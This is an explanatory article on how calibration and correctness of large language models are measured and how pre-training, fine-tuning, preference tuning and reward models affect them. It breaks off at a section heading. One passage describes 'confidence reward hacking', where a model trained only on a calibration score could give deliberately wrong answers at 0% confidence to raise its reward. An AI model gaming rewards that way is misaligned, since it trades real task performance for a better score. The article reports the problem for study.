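# Calibration and correctness as training targets for large language models, and when improving one harms the other

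## What is the difference between a correct model and a calibrated one?

How much people can rely on a large language model's answers depends on both its correctness and its calibration. Correctness, or accuracy, is the share of questions it answers correctly. Calibration is how closely its confidence matches its success rate, where confidence is the probability, from 0 to 1, that it assigns to an answer being right. If a model is calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 0.7 confidence are right, and the same match holds at every other confidence level. Developers can train a model for correctness, calibration, or both, but training that improves one can harm the other.

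Neither property implies the other. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that a model is perfectly calibrated if it gives 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time. However, its confidence scores don't help identify which answers are wrong. A model can also be right 90% of the time and express just as much confidence in the 10% of answers it gets wrong. Developers publish far more about correctness than about calibration. The paper reviewed the public reports on nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found results on dozens of benchmarks but no calibration figures.

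Before today's language models existed, some image-recognition networks were already more accurate but less well calibrated than older ones. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) compared a small, older network with a 110-layer one on the same labelled pictures. The small network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The large network was right more often but was overconfident, meaning that its average confidence was well above its accuracy. During one part of the large network's training, its error rate on unseen pictures fell from 29% to 27% while its probability estimates got worse. Guo and colleagues concluded that the network was gaining accuracy at the expense of those estimates.

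### Three models and one hundred questions

Written formally, perfect calibration requires that

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

No finite test can check this directly, because confidence can take any value on the scale and only a few answers will fall near each one. The usual way round the problem is to sort answers into groups by confidence (ten bands of equal width, say) and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error, or ECE, averages those gaps:

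ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |aₖ − cₖ|

where N is the number of answers, nₖ the number in group k, aₖ the accuracy of that group and cₖ its average confidence. Zero is perfect. For a sense of scale, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) translates a gap of 0.25 into betting odds: a model that claims about 95% and is right 70% of the time is offering 19 to 1 on a bet whose fair odds are 7 to 3.

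Three imaginary models answer the same 100 questions. Model A gets 80 right and gives 99% confidence every time. Model B gets 60 right. It gives 90% confidence on 50 questions, of which it gets 45 right, and 30% on the other 50, of which it gets 15 right. Model C also gets 60 right and gives 60% confidence every time.

Model A's answers all fall into one group, so its ECE is |0.80 − 0.99| = 0.19. Models B and C both have an ECE of 0, but only B's confidence helps a person choose which answers to keep. Of B's 50 high-confidence answers, 45 are right, while 50 answers picked from C would include 30 right ones on average.

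So calibration alone is easy to achieve. Anyone who knows a model's overall accuracy can drive its ECE to zero by attaching that number to every answer. Weather forecasters call the equivalent a climatological forecast, which gives the long-run frequency of rain as the chance of rain every day of the year. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) notes that such forecasts are calibrated by construction but often lack sharpness, meaning that their probabilities are seldom close to 0 or 1. It states the goal as making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration.

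What B has and C lacks is confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) treats this as a second facet of good confidence, under the name of sensitivity. The usual measure of it is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which has a simple reading:

AUROC = P(a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one), with ties counting half.

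Models A and C each give a single number, so every comparison is a tie and both have an AUROC of 0.5, the same as a coin toss. For B there are 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,575 pairs, the two tie in 750, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 75, so B's AUROC is 0.81. AUROC is also incomplete, because it depends only on the order of the confidences. If B gave 99% and 98% instead of 90% and 30%, its AUROC would stay at 0.81 while its ECE rose from 0 to 0.385.

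### The Brier score

A third measure takes in both things. Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, proposed it for rain forecasts, and in its modern form for right-or-wrong outcomes it is the mean squared difference between confidence and result:

Brier score = (1 / N) × Σ (cᵢ − zᵢ)²

Here cᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and zᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) sums over both "rain" and "no rain", so its scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice the modern ones. Brier's example used ten real forecasts, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. The forecasts scored 0.19. A forecaster with no skill who gave a 30% chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42.

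That comparison already contains the idea of splitting the score, which the meteorologist Allan Murphy worked out in 1973. Group the answers by the exact confidence given, write a for overall accuracy, and the Brier score equals

calibration − resolution + uncertainty

- calibration = Σ (nₖ / N) × (cₖ − aₖ)², the squared version of the gap in ECE;
- resolution = Σ (nₖ / N) × (aₖ − a)², which grows as the groups differ more in accuracy;
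- uncertainty = a × (1 − a), which depends on overall accuracy and nothing else.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Calibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.036 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.196 |
| B | 0.60 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.60 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Model B has the best Brier score, and its lead over C comes entirely from resolution. Model A's confidence is badly wrong and C's is exactly right, yet A scores better than C because it answers more questions correctly, which makes its uncertainty term smaller. If A had given 80% each time, it would have scored 0.16. Its overconfidence adds only 0.036 to that, so the Brier score partly measures accuracy. Whether a user should prefer A's twenty extra right answers or B's usable confidence depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

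### Proper scoring rules

The Brier score belongs to a family called proper scoring rules. A rule is proper if no forecaster can improve the expected score by reporting anything other than their true probability, and strictly proper if every other report makes the expected score worse. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. If an answer is right with probability p and the confidence given is c, the expected score is

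p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term does not contain c, so the average penalty is smallest when c = p, which makes the first term zero. This result depends on squaring the distance between c and the outcome. Using the plain distance instead would reward exaggerated confidence. With p = 0.6, honest confidence of 60% would receive an average penalty of 0.48, while a claim of certainty would receive only 0.40.

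ECE is not a proper scoring rule either, a criticism that *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) repeats. As a result, judging a model by ECE alone gives it no credit for distinguishing questions it gets right 90% of the time from those it gets right 30% of the time, as Models B and C show.

Another proper rule, the logarithmic score, gives a penalty of −ln(c) for a right answer and −ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. On this rule B scores 0.47, C scores 0.67 and A scores 0.93, so A drops from second place to last. This happens because the logarithmic penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as confidence approaches 100%, whereas the Brier penalty never exceeds 1. Every strictly proper rule gives the best expected score for honestly reported confidence, but the rules differ in how heavily each penalizes departures from it. That difference becomes important once developers use the rules as training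 rewards.

### Why a language model is unlike a weather forecaster

Brier worried about forecasters who hedge or play the system, and he wrote that a scoring scheme "should influence the forecaster in no undesirable way". His score meets this requirement when the forecast is for rain, because forecasters can't affect the weather and the score can change only the probability they report.

A language model writes both an answer and its confidence that the answer is right, so it can change the probability it is forecasting by choosing a different answer. An honest forecast has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.24 for an answer with a 60% chance of being right and 0 for an answer that is certain to be wrong and given with 0% confidence. Because lower scores are better, a model trained on that score alone would do better to give a nonsense answer with 0% confidence than to make an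 honest attempt at a hard question. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) raise this worry about mixing calibration into a reward. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call the behaviour confidence reward hacking. Whether it earns a higher reward depends on how the reward combines correctness and calibration.

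A proper scoring rule gives a model its best expected score on a fixed event when the model reports its actual probability estimate. But when the model also chooses the answer, its choice determines which event is scored, and a proper rule alone doesn't ensure that it chooses an accurate answer.

### Where the confidence number comes from

A weather forecaster's confidence is whatever the forecaster writes. For a language model there are at least three places to look.

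The first is the model's own token probabilities. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it wrote gives a probability for the whole answer. This product is tiny for long answers, so researchers often take its T-th root, where T is the number of tokens in the answer. They can compute this number without asking the model for its confidence, but it depends on choices such as which tokens count as the answer. In one variant, P(True), researchers show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability of the token "True".

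Stated confidence is a probability that the model writes with its answer, as in "I am 80% sure." Many papers call it verbalized confidence. Models can be prompted or trained to give it, and the exact wording of the prompt affects it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that it deserves study in its own right because users and programs that act on a model's output usually see only the text.

Agreement between samples, also known as self-consistency, measures a model's confidence without access to its internals. The researcher asks the model the same question many times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counts how often it gives the same answer. If seven of ten samples agree, the confidence is 70%. The method requires a separate run for each sample, and it assigns full confidence to a wrong answer when the model makes the same mistake every time.

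These readings can differ within a single model. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with a reward for right answers only, on a modified version of HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require facts from more than one paragraph. The trained model got 63% right. Its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, while the average probability of its answer tokens had almost the same ECE, 0.36, but an AUROC of 0.72. Both readings were far too high, but only the token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones. Damani and colleagues attribute the inflated token probabilities to the written reasoning before the answer, which has typically committed the model to an answer by the time it writes one. A claim that a type of training harms calibration is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which reading it concerns.

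### The stages of training

Most developers build a language model in several stages, and each one could in principle help or hurt calibration. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its makers published the data and intermediate versions of the model from every stage.

Training starts with a base model, which learns only to predict the next token of existing text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports a main run of up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then 100 billion more emphasizing mathematics, code and general knowledge, and finally a batch of long documents. The standard objective at this stage is the logarithmic score applied to each next token. So base training already uses a proper scoring rule, but it scores predictions of the next token rather than predictions of whether an answer is true.

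Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the training on example answers, so that the model responds to a question instead of just continuing the text. For the version of Olmo 3 that reasons at length, the examples include long written chains of thought. The model still learns to predict tokens, but they now come from answers the developers selected.

The next stage, preference tuning, uses comparisons in which one of two answers to the same prompt is marked as better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes it, developers first train a separate reward model on people's pairwise judgments. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which the Olmo team used, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs.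 Both methods train the model to give the answer a judge prefers, which may not be the correct one.

The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A common algorithm for this, GRPO, samples several answers to the same question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The reward doesn't depend on the model's confidence, so a lucky guess scores the same as a correct answer the model was sure of, and "I don't know" scores 0, like a mistake.

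The order is a convention, and developers sometimes skip stages. One branch of Olmo 3 goes straight from the base model to RLVR, and Damani and colleagues did the same with Qwen2.5-7B. These experiments help isolate RLVR's effect on confidence, because no other stage could have changed it.

### When ECE falls because accuracy rises

Gneiting and Raftery caution that scores are directly comparable only if they refer to exactly the same set of situations. Two weather forecasters in the same city meet that condition, but two language models taking the same exam do not, because each model's confidence concerns its own answers. The same problem arises when comparing a model's ECE before and after a stage of training.

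Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, show the effect with a model that gives the same confidence q to everything and has accuracy a:

ECE = |a − q|

Brier score = q² + a(1 − 2q)

If the model is overconfident, ECE is q − a, so it shrinks as a grows. Suppose Model A learns to answer 90 questions correctly instead of 80 but still states 99% confidence every time. Its ECE drops from 0.19 to 0.09 and its Brier score from 0.196 to 0.098.

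In the HotpotQA experiment, the base model got 39.7% of questions right, with an ECE of 0.53 and an AUROC of 0.54. After training for correctness alone, it got 63.0% right, with an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. With a = 0.63 and q = 1, the two formulas both give 0.37, which matches the ECE and the Brier score that Damani and colleagues measured. These scores, together with the AUROC, are what we would expect from a model that claims certainty on practically every question. Training improved calibration on this task as measured by ECE, but it removed what little information the model's stated confidence had carried about which answers were right.

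Yang and colleagues found the same confusion across open models of several families, on five sets of questions. The larger the accuracy gap between two models, the larger the apparent gap in calibration, with a correlation of −0.67. They propose three corrections, one of which reweights a model's right and wrong answers until its accuracy matches the other model's. Applied to Model A, with its accuracy brought down to C's 60%, this correction raises both its ECE and its Brier score to 0.39. Model A then scores worse than C, whose Brier score is 0.24, which reverses their earlier order. Such reversals were common in their data. When they compared small models with large ones, and models with and without extended reasoning, the model with the better uncorrected ECE stayed ahead under all three corrections in only 28% of 120 cases.

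The correction can make a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated. Suppose a version of Model A gives 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. Reweighting its answers to 60% accuracy gives it an ECE of 0.20. No single adjusted number is sufficient, so it is safer to report accuracy and AUROC alongside any change in ECE.

Among recent leading models, the more accurate ones tend to be better calibrated, but the relationship is loose. On the proof problems in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Gemini 3 had the second-best performance but an ECE of 0.27, more than twice that of GPT-5.2, while Claude Opus 4.5 was much better calibrated but only 41% accurate. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) went beyond ECE and measured how much information token probabilities carry about whether an answer is right. Across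 224,000 trials with four small models, this measure varied by a factor of almost two and was not higher for the more accurate models. Its rank correlation with accuracy was −0.80 on one set of questions and zero on another, though four models are too few to establish a negative relationship. However, ranking the models by this measure gave exactly the same order as ranking them by how much accuracy they gained from abstention (declining to answer when confidence was low).

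## Does preference tuning make a model's confidence less reliable?

Preference tuning usually makes the probabilities a model gives to its possible answers less reliable, but the results for stated confidence are mixed. Most of the evidence compares a base model with the chat model that the developer released. Several stages of training usually separate the two, and any of them could have changed the model's calibration. Only a few experiments measure the same model before and after each stage.

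### Results from 2022 to 2024

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, is an early source for the view that base models start out well calibrated. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities their base models gave to the options roughly matched how often those options were right, and more closely in larger models. The paper also introduced the P(True) method.

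The best-known comparison is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI tested the model before and after post-training on the same part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and measured its confidence by the probabilities it gave to the letters A, B, C and D. The model was highly calibrated before post-training, but afterward its confidence no longer matched its accuracy well, and OpenAI wrote that post-training "hurts calibration significantly".

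Post-training damaged GPT-4's calibration without improving its average performance on the multiple-choice parts of the exams that OpenAI tried, where the base and finished models did equally well. It greatly improved performance on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models to repeat common falsehoods. OpenAI withheld the model's size, how it built the training data and most details of its training method. It disclosed that post-training combined RLHF with additional supervised examples and with rule-based rewards for safe behavior, but readers can't tell which of the three damaged the calibration.

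Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, measured the effects of fine-tuning and RLHF separately. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, an open base model, on either Alpaca, a set of example answers that an OpenAI model generated from 175 seed tasks, or OpenAssistant, a set that volunteers wrote. They then measured ECE on ordinary text, facts from Wikipedia and MMLU. Fine-tuning generally made calibration worse, and the damage grew with repeated passes through the data. Alpaca did more harm than OpenAssistant, which they attributed to Alpaca's repetitive content. When they applied RLHF to the Alpaca-tuned model, they found no significant further damage.

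This result points to supervised fine-tuning as the cause, but it is weak evidence that preference tuning is harmless. Zhu and colleagues ran the RLHF stage with LoRA, which freezes the model's original weights and trains a small set of extra ones. They had already found that LoRA almost stopped calibration from deteriorating during supervised fine-tuning, with ECE often changing by only about 0.001 over the course of training. So RLHF may have done little damage because LoRA limited how much the model could change. The model's calibration was also already poor when RLHF began, and the preference judgments came from GPT-4 instead of people.

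Oh and Hwang (2024), in *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?*, compared seven open base models with their tuned versions on five sets of multiple-choice questions. At first they found no consistent trade-off, because ECE fell after tuning for some combinations of model and task. One was Qwen2-72B on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage. They then switched to static calibration error, which also accounts for the confidence a model gives to the options it doesn't choose. For those combinations, this error rose or barely changed.

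The result also depended on how they measured confidence. When they scored each option by the probability of the least likely token in its text, static calibration error fell after tuning for Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on two of the tasks, by 1% to 6%. When they used the probability of the option's letter instead, the error rose for every model on every task. They consider the letter method the stricter test because the options' letters don't overlap, while their texts often do (such as four masses that differ only in an exponent).

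Oh and Hwang conclude that tuning consistently harms calibration under strict conditions. Those conditions are reasonable, but Oh and Hwang chose static calibration error after seeing that it rose more consistently than ECE, so some of the consistency comes from that choice. It is harder to dismiss their finding that the models ranked in almost the same order on every task by how much their calibration worsened, with OLMo-7B worsening most and Qwen2-72B least. Because the models are similar in structure, Oh and Hwang attribute the differences mainly to the data and algorithms each developer used for tuning.

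They were building on *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), in which Katherine Tian and colleagues had reached a more hopeful conclusion. Tian's team tested ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, all tuned with RLHF, on questions from TriviaQA, SciQ and TruthfulQA. The models' stated confidence was typically better calibrated than their token probabilities, often with about half the expected calibration error (ECE). This suggests that users could get a more reliable number by asking the model for one. But the study compared two measures of confidence in the same tuned models, so it doesn't show whether tuning had made stated confidence better or worse calibrated than the base model's.

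### Why base models are calibrated

A model's confidence is easy to read when it answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter, but most answers aren't single letters. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" mean the same thing and have very different token probabilities. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues measured confidence in the meaning instead. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, often with the help of another language model, and used the agreement between answers as the measure of confidence. They counted the model as right if the largest group's answer was right.

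More than 650 experiments on mathematics and factual questions tested base and tuned models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered immediately, whether in a phrase or a full sentence. Their calibration was about the same regardless of size or accuracy. The tuned models were often miscalibrated, and typically overconfident.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain the base models' calibration by the way that training lowers the logarithmic penalty. Suppose that on some set of questions a base model puts 70% of its probability on one meaning, but that meaning is right only 60% of the time. If we count only whether the right answer has that meaning or another one, the average penalty is

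−0.6 × ln(0.7) − 0.4 × ln(0.3) ≈ 0.696

If the model instead gave all the wordings of its favorite answer 60% in total, and everything else 40%, the penalty would be

−0.6 × ln(0.6) − 0.4 × ln(0.4) ≈ 0.673

Adjusting a miscalibrated model's probabilities can therefore reduce the penalty. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no such adjustment would help. They then assume, with only partial proofs, that training a base model makes any such adjustment that is easy to learn.

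An adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can estimate, before it writes the first token, how its answers will be distributed. This is plausible when the question asks for the capital of France, but less so when it requires a long calculation. Nakkiran and colleagues tested the idea by training small add-ons for Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of each model's answers from the question alone. Where the add-on predicted this well, the model was also well calibrated.

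By the same argument, calibration may fail when a model works through a problem in writing, because the answer isn't settled until the end. Base models that reasoned step by step on mathematics were poorly calibrated because they were underconfident. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but it appeared in well under 100% of the samples. So reasoning can make a model more accurate and less calibrated without any further training.

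Unlike supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning doesn't minimize the logarithmic penalty on right answers, so this theory gives no reason to expect calibration to survive it, though it doesn't rule that out. Nakkiran and colleagues tested three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one after supervised fine-tuning, and one after both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This is more direct evidence against preference tuning than any comparison between a base model and a finished chat model, but it comes from a single family of 7-billion-parameter models.

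The result seems to contradict Zhu and colleagues' finding that supervised fine-tuning caused the damage, but both could be right because the theory applies to questions that resemble the training data. Repeated passes through a small, uniform collection such as Alpaca can keep lowering the penalty on that collection while the model's probabilities on other questions get worse, which would explain why more training did more harm. Nakkiran and colleagues offer a similar explanation for overconfident image-recognition networks, whose developers often keep training for accuracy after the penalty on unseen pictures has begun to rise. Whether supervised fine-tuning harms calibration may therefore depend on how varied the examples are and how long training lasts.

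### Six newer models before and after tuning

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) makes a comparison like OpenAI's, using six newer open models. It tests them on MMLU and measures confidence by the probabilities of the answer letters. In the table, "tuned" means the released chat version, used in its normal chat format.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | ECE, base | ECE, tuned | Brier score, base | Brier score, tuned |
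|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.167 | 0.171 | 0.201 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.109 | 0.123 | 0.143 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.242 | 0.171 | 0.246 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.137 | 0.114 | 0.143 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.421 | 0.197 | 0.416 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.245 | 0.142 | 0.245 |

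All six models became more accurate and less calibrated. Higher accuracy can't explain the worse scores, since on its own it would tend to improve an overconfident model's ECE and Brier score. ECE rose by widely different amounts, about 0.05 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.36 for Gemma 3 4B. The tuned Gemma's ECE and Brier score are both about 0.42, almost exactly what a model would get if it were right 58% of the time and reported 100% confidence on every question.

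Part of the increase in calibration error after tuning comes from the chat format. Chat models receive text in a template that marks which parts the user wrote and which the model wrote. Earlier comparisons had tested tuned models only with this template, but Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested them without it. Tuning alone raised ECE by 0.131 on average, and adding the template raised it by a further 0.027. Most of the increase therefore came from tuning itself, although we can't tell from these models how much came from preference tuning specifically.

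### Why stated confidence can give a different answer

Tuning can make one measure of a model's confidence less reliable while making another more reliable. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) compared base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on three sets of multiple-choice questions. It measured confidence from the probabilities each model gave the possible answers, and by asking the model to state the probability that its chosen answer was right. After tuning, the expected calibration error (ECE) of the answer probabilities was higher in all nine comparisons, while the ECE of stated confidence was lower in six and higher in three.

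Llama-3.1-8B shows how this can happen. ARC-Easy is a set of grade-school science questions, and MMLU is harder.

| Test and version | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, base | 82.2% | 49.2% | 0.330 |
| ARC-Easy, tuned | 82.2% | 90.4% | 0.085 |
| MMLU, base | 64.1% | 48.2% | 0.166 |
| MMLU, tuned | 68.4% | 91.8% | 0.237 |

The base model's average stated confidence was about 50% on both tests, and the tuned model's was about 90%. The increase improved calibration on the easy questions, where the base model's confidence had been far below its accuracy, and worsened it on the harder ones. The tuned model's ECE nearly equals the gap between its average confidence and its accuracy, so a model that gave a confidence of about 91% for every answer would have a similar ECE. As in the HotpotQA experiment, a lower ECE doesn't mean that the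 model became better at distinguishing its correct answers from its wrong ones.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested stated confidence, and found it worse calibrated in all six tuned models than in their base versions, whether the models gave percentages or chose from a scale of phrases running from "very low" to "very high". P(True) also got worse. Their test differed in asking for confidence in each of a question's four options in turn, three of which are always wrong. A model that gave 90% to every option would have an ECE of 0.65. If it gave 90% only to its own chosen answers and got 82% of them right, as Llama did on ARC-Easy, its ECE would be 0.08. A general rise in confidence therefore looks much more harmful when models rate every option than when they rate only their chosen answers.

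The two experiments disagree on whether a tuned model's stated confidence is better calibrated than its answer probabilities, so they don't support a general rule that it is. Proskurina and colleagues found stated confidence worse calibrated in eight of the nine tuned cases and equal in the other. Tian and colleagues found the opposite, but they tested large commercial models from 2023 on a different set of questions. Either difference could explain the conflicting results, so developers who want to use stated confidence need to test it on their own model and task.

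### Models trust an answer more when it appears to be their own

The chat template made calibration slightly worse, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suspected that this was because it presents the answer as the model's own. To test this, they supplied an answer to each question and asked the six tuned models how likely it was to be right. They presented the answer either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message.

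The models were more confident in answers presented as their own. On MMLU, their average confidence was 16 percentage points higher with P(True), 18 points higher with stated percentages and 27 points higher with the scale of phrases. ECE was also higher, by 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26 respectively. The effect also appeared on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and a version of MMLU without listed options, though it was usually smaller.

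Only one of the four options can be right, so a consistent model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The average total ranged from about 198% to 315%, depending on the method, when the answers appeared as the model's own, and from about 135% to 243% when they came from the user. Language models are known for sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, but that would have produced higher totals for the user's answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is right.

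One recommended remedy, which needs no retraining, is to present the model's answer as if the user had written it and then ask the model for its confidence. This brought calibration closer to that of the base models and sometimes made it better. However, three-quarters of the options in the main test were wrong, so anything that lowered an overconfident model's confidence across the board would have improved its score. The prompts also differed slightly, with "your answer" in one and "the answer" in the other, which may account for some of the effect.

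The same experiment included GPT-5.2, a leading commercial model. When the answer appeared as its own, its confidence on MMLU was 8 points higher with P(True), 11 points higher with percentages and 22 points higher with phrases. ECE rose by 0.08, 0.09 and 0.11 respectively. These figures compare two ways of questioning the tuned model, so they don't show how well calibrated its base version was. The ECE results for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 on proof problems don't show how well calibrated the base versions were either. Researchers outside OpenAI can't compare GPT-5.2 before and after tuning without access to its base model, and developers have mostly not published such comparisons themselves. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe the GPT-4 report as a notable exception. The evidence that tuning harms calibration in leading commercial models therefore still consists largely of a 2023 test and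 results from much smaller open models.

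## Why do reward models and preference training favour confident answers?

Preference tuning can raise both the confidence a language model states and the confidence implied by its token probabilities. Reward models tend to give higher scores to answers that sound sure, whether or not they are correct, and this encourages the language model to state high confidence. The training also tends to concentrate probability on the answer most people preferred, even if many preferred another. This makes token probabilities more extreme, and it would happen even if the reward model had no bias toward confident wording.

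### What a reward model learns

Most reward models learn from people's pairwise judgments by using the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by comparing them in pairs. Each answer gets a score R, and the difference between two scores gives a probability:

P(a person prefers A to B) = σ(R_A − R_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 0.85 gives 70% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the average of

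loss = −ln σ(R_chosen − R_rejected)

The reward model's loss is again the logarithmic score, here applied to which of two answers a person prefers, so with enough data the model could make calibrated predictions of people's preferences. But the loss has no term for whether either answer is true or whether its confidence is warranted. If people choose confident answers more often than they reject them, the reward model can lower its loss by giving those answers higher rewards.

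The scores also have no fixed zero point. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to one prompt leaves the differences between those scores unchanged, so we can't compare a score of 2 on one question with a score of 5 on another. We also can't read a score as the chance that an answer is right. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) tried this in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* by applying σ to the raw scores of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a strong open reward model. They got 0.90, but the true share of right answers was 0.47.

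Disagreement between raters is a further problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the Bradley–Terry model assumes all raters share the same preferences. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), developers train reward models to predict the majority's choice and drop or give less weight to items on which raters disagree strongly. The resulting score doesn't show whether raters were closely split.

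### Identical answers with different confidence scores

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models favor stated confidence for its own sake. They used RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each come with a better answer ("chosen") and a worse one ("rejected"). To each answer they added a line such as "Confidence: 9", choosing the number at random from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low. An instruction before the prompt explained the scale. They compared scores in four modes:

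- the original chosen and rejected answers, with no confidence attached;
- the chosen answer with low confidence against the rejected answer with high confidence;
- the chosen answer with high confidence against the same answer with low confidence;
- the rejected answer with high confidence against the same answer with low confidence.

They reported detailed results for ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, a reward model, and Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a language model tuned with DPO. A DPO model can act as a reward model by scoring an answer by how much tuning raised its probability. Without confidence scores, both models usually scored the chosen answer higher. They favored the rejected answer much more often when it had the higher confidence. When the same answer appeared twice with different confidence, both models consistently favored the high-confidence copy, even if the answer was a rejected one. The other reward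 models they tested had the same bias to varying degrees. The bias was weaker, but still present, without the instruction explaining the confidence scale.

Few ordinary answers end with a confidence score, so this test is somewhat artificial. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, used words instead. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before some answers and "The answer is" before others, and tested five reward models, four of them at or near the state of the art. They argue that an unbiased reward model that knows the subject should rank the answers in this order:

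right and direct ≥ right but hedged ≥ wrong but hedged ≥ wrong and direct

All five models ranked the wrong answers backward, significantly preferring direct ones to hedged ones. They were also 22.6% less accurate on average at picking a right answer over a wrong one when the right answer was hedged.

A preference for direct wrong answers is a clearer sign of bias than a preference for direct right ones. Giving a right answer less credit for being hedged is reasonable, and the Brier score does the same, with a penalty of 0.16 at 60% confidence and 0 at 100%. For a wrong answer, the Brier penalty rises from 0.36 at 60% confidence to 1 at 100%. A reward model that prefers the direct version in both cases is rewarding confidence whether or not the answer is right.

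Fein and colleagues partly removed the bias without retraining. They averaged a reward model's internal activations separately for hedged and direct answers, took the difference as a "hedging" direction, and subtracted that direction before the model computed its score. All five models then preferred hedged wrong answers more often, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, stayed at 70.1%.

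Fein and colleagues applied the same method to answers labeled with low, medium or high confidence. They measured the correlation between the label each reward model favored and whether the model had identified the right answer. For one Skywork model, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39. For another it fell from 0.35 to 0.13, apparently because the subtracted direction also carried useful information about correctness. A half-strength correction avoided this loss but barely improved on the original. They did not train a language model with the corrected reward models, so the effect on a trained model's confidence is unknown. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting one bias can shift the pressure of training onto another. A penalty on length, for instance, could also discourage hedging, since models can write longer answers when they are unsure.

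### Do people mark down hedged answers?

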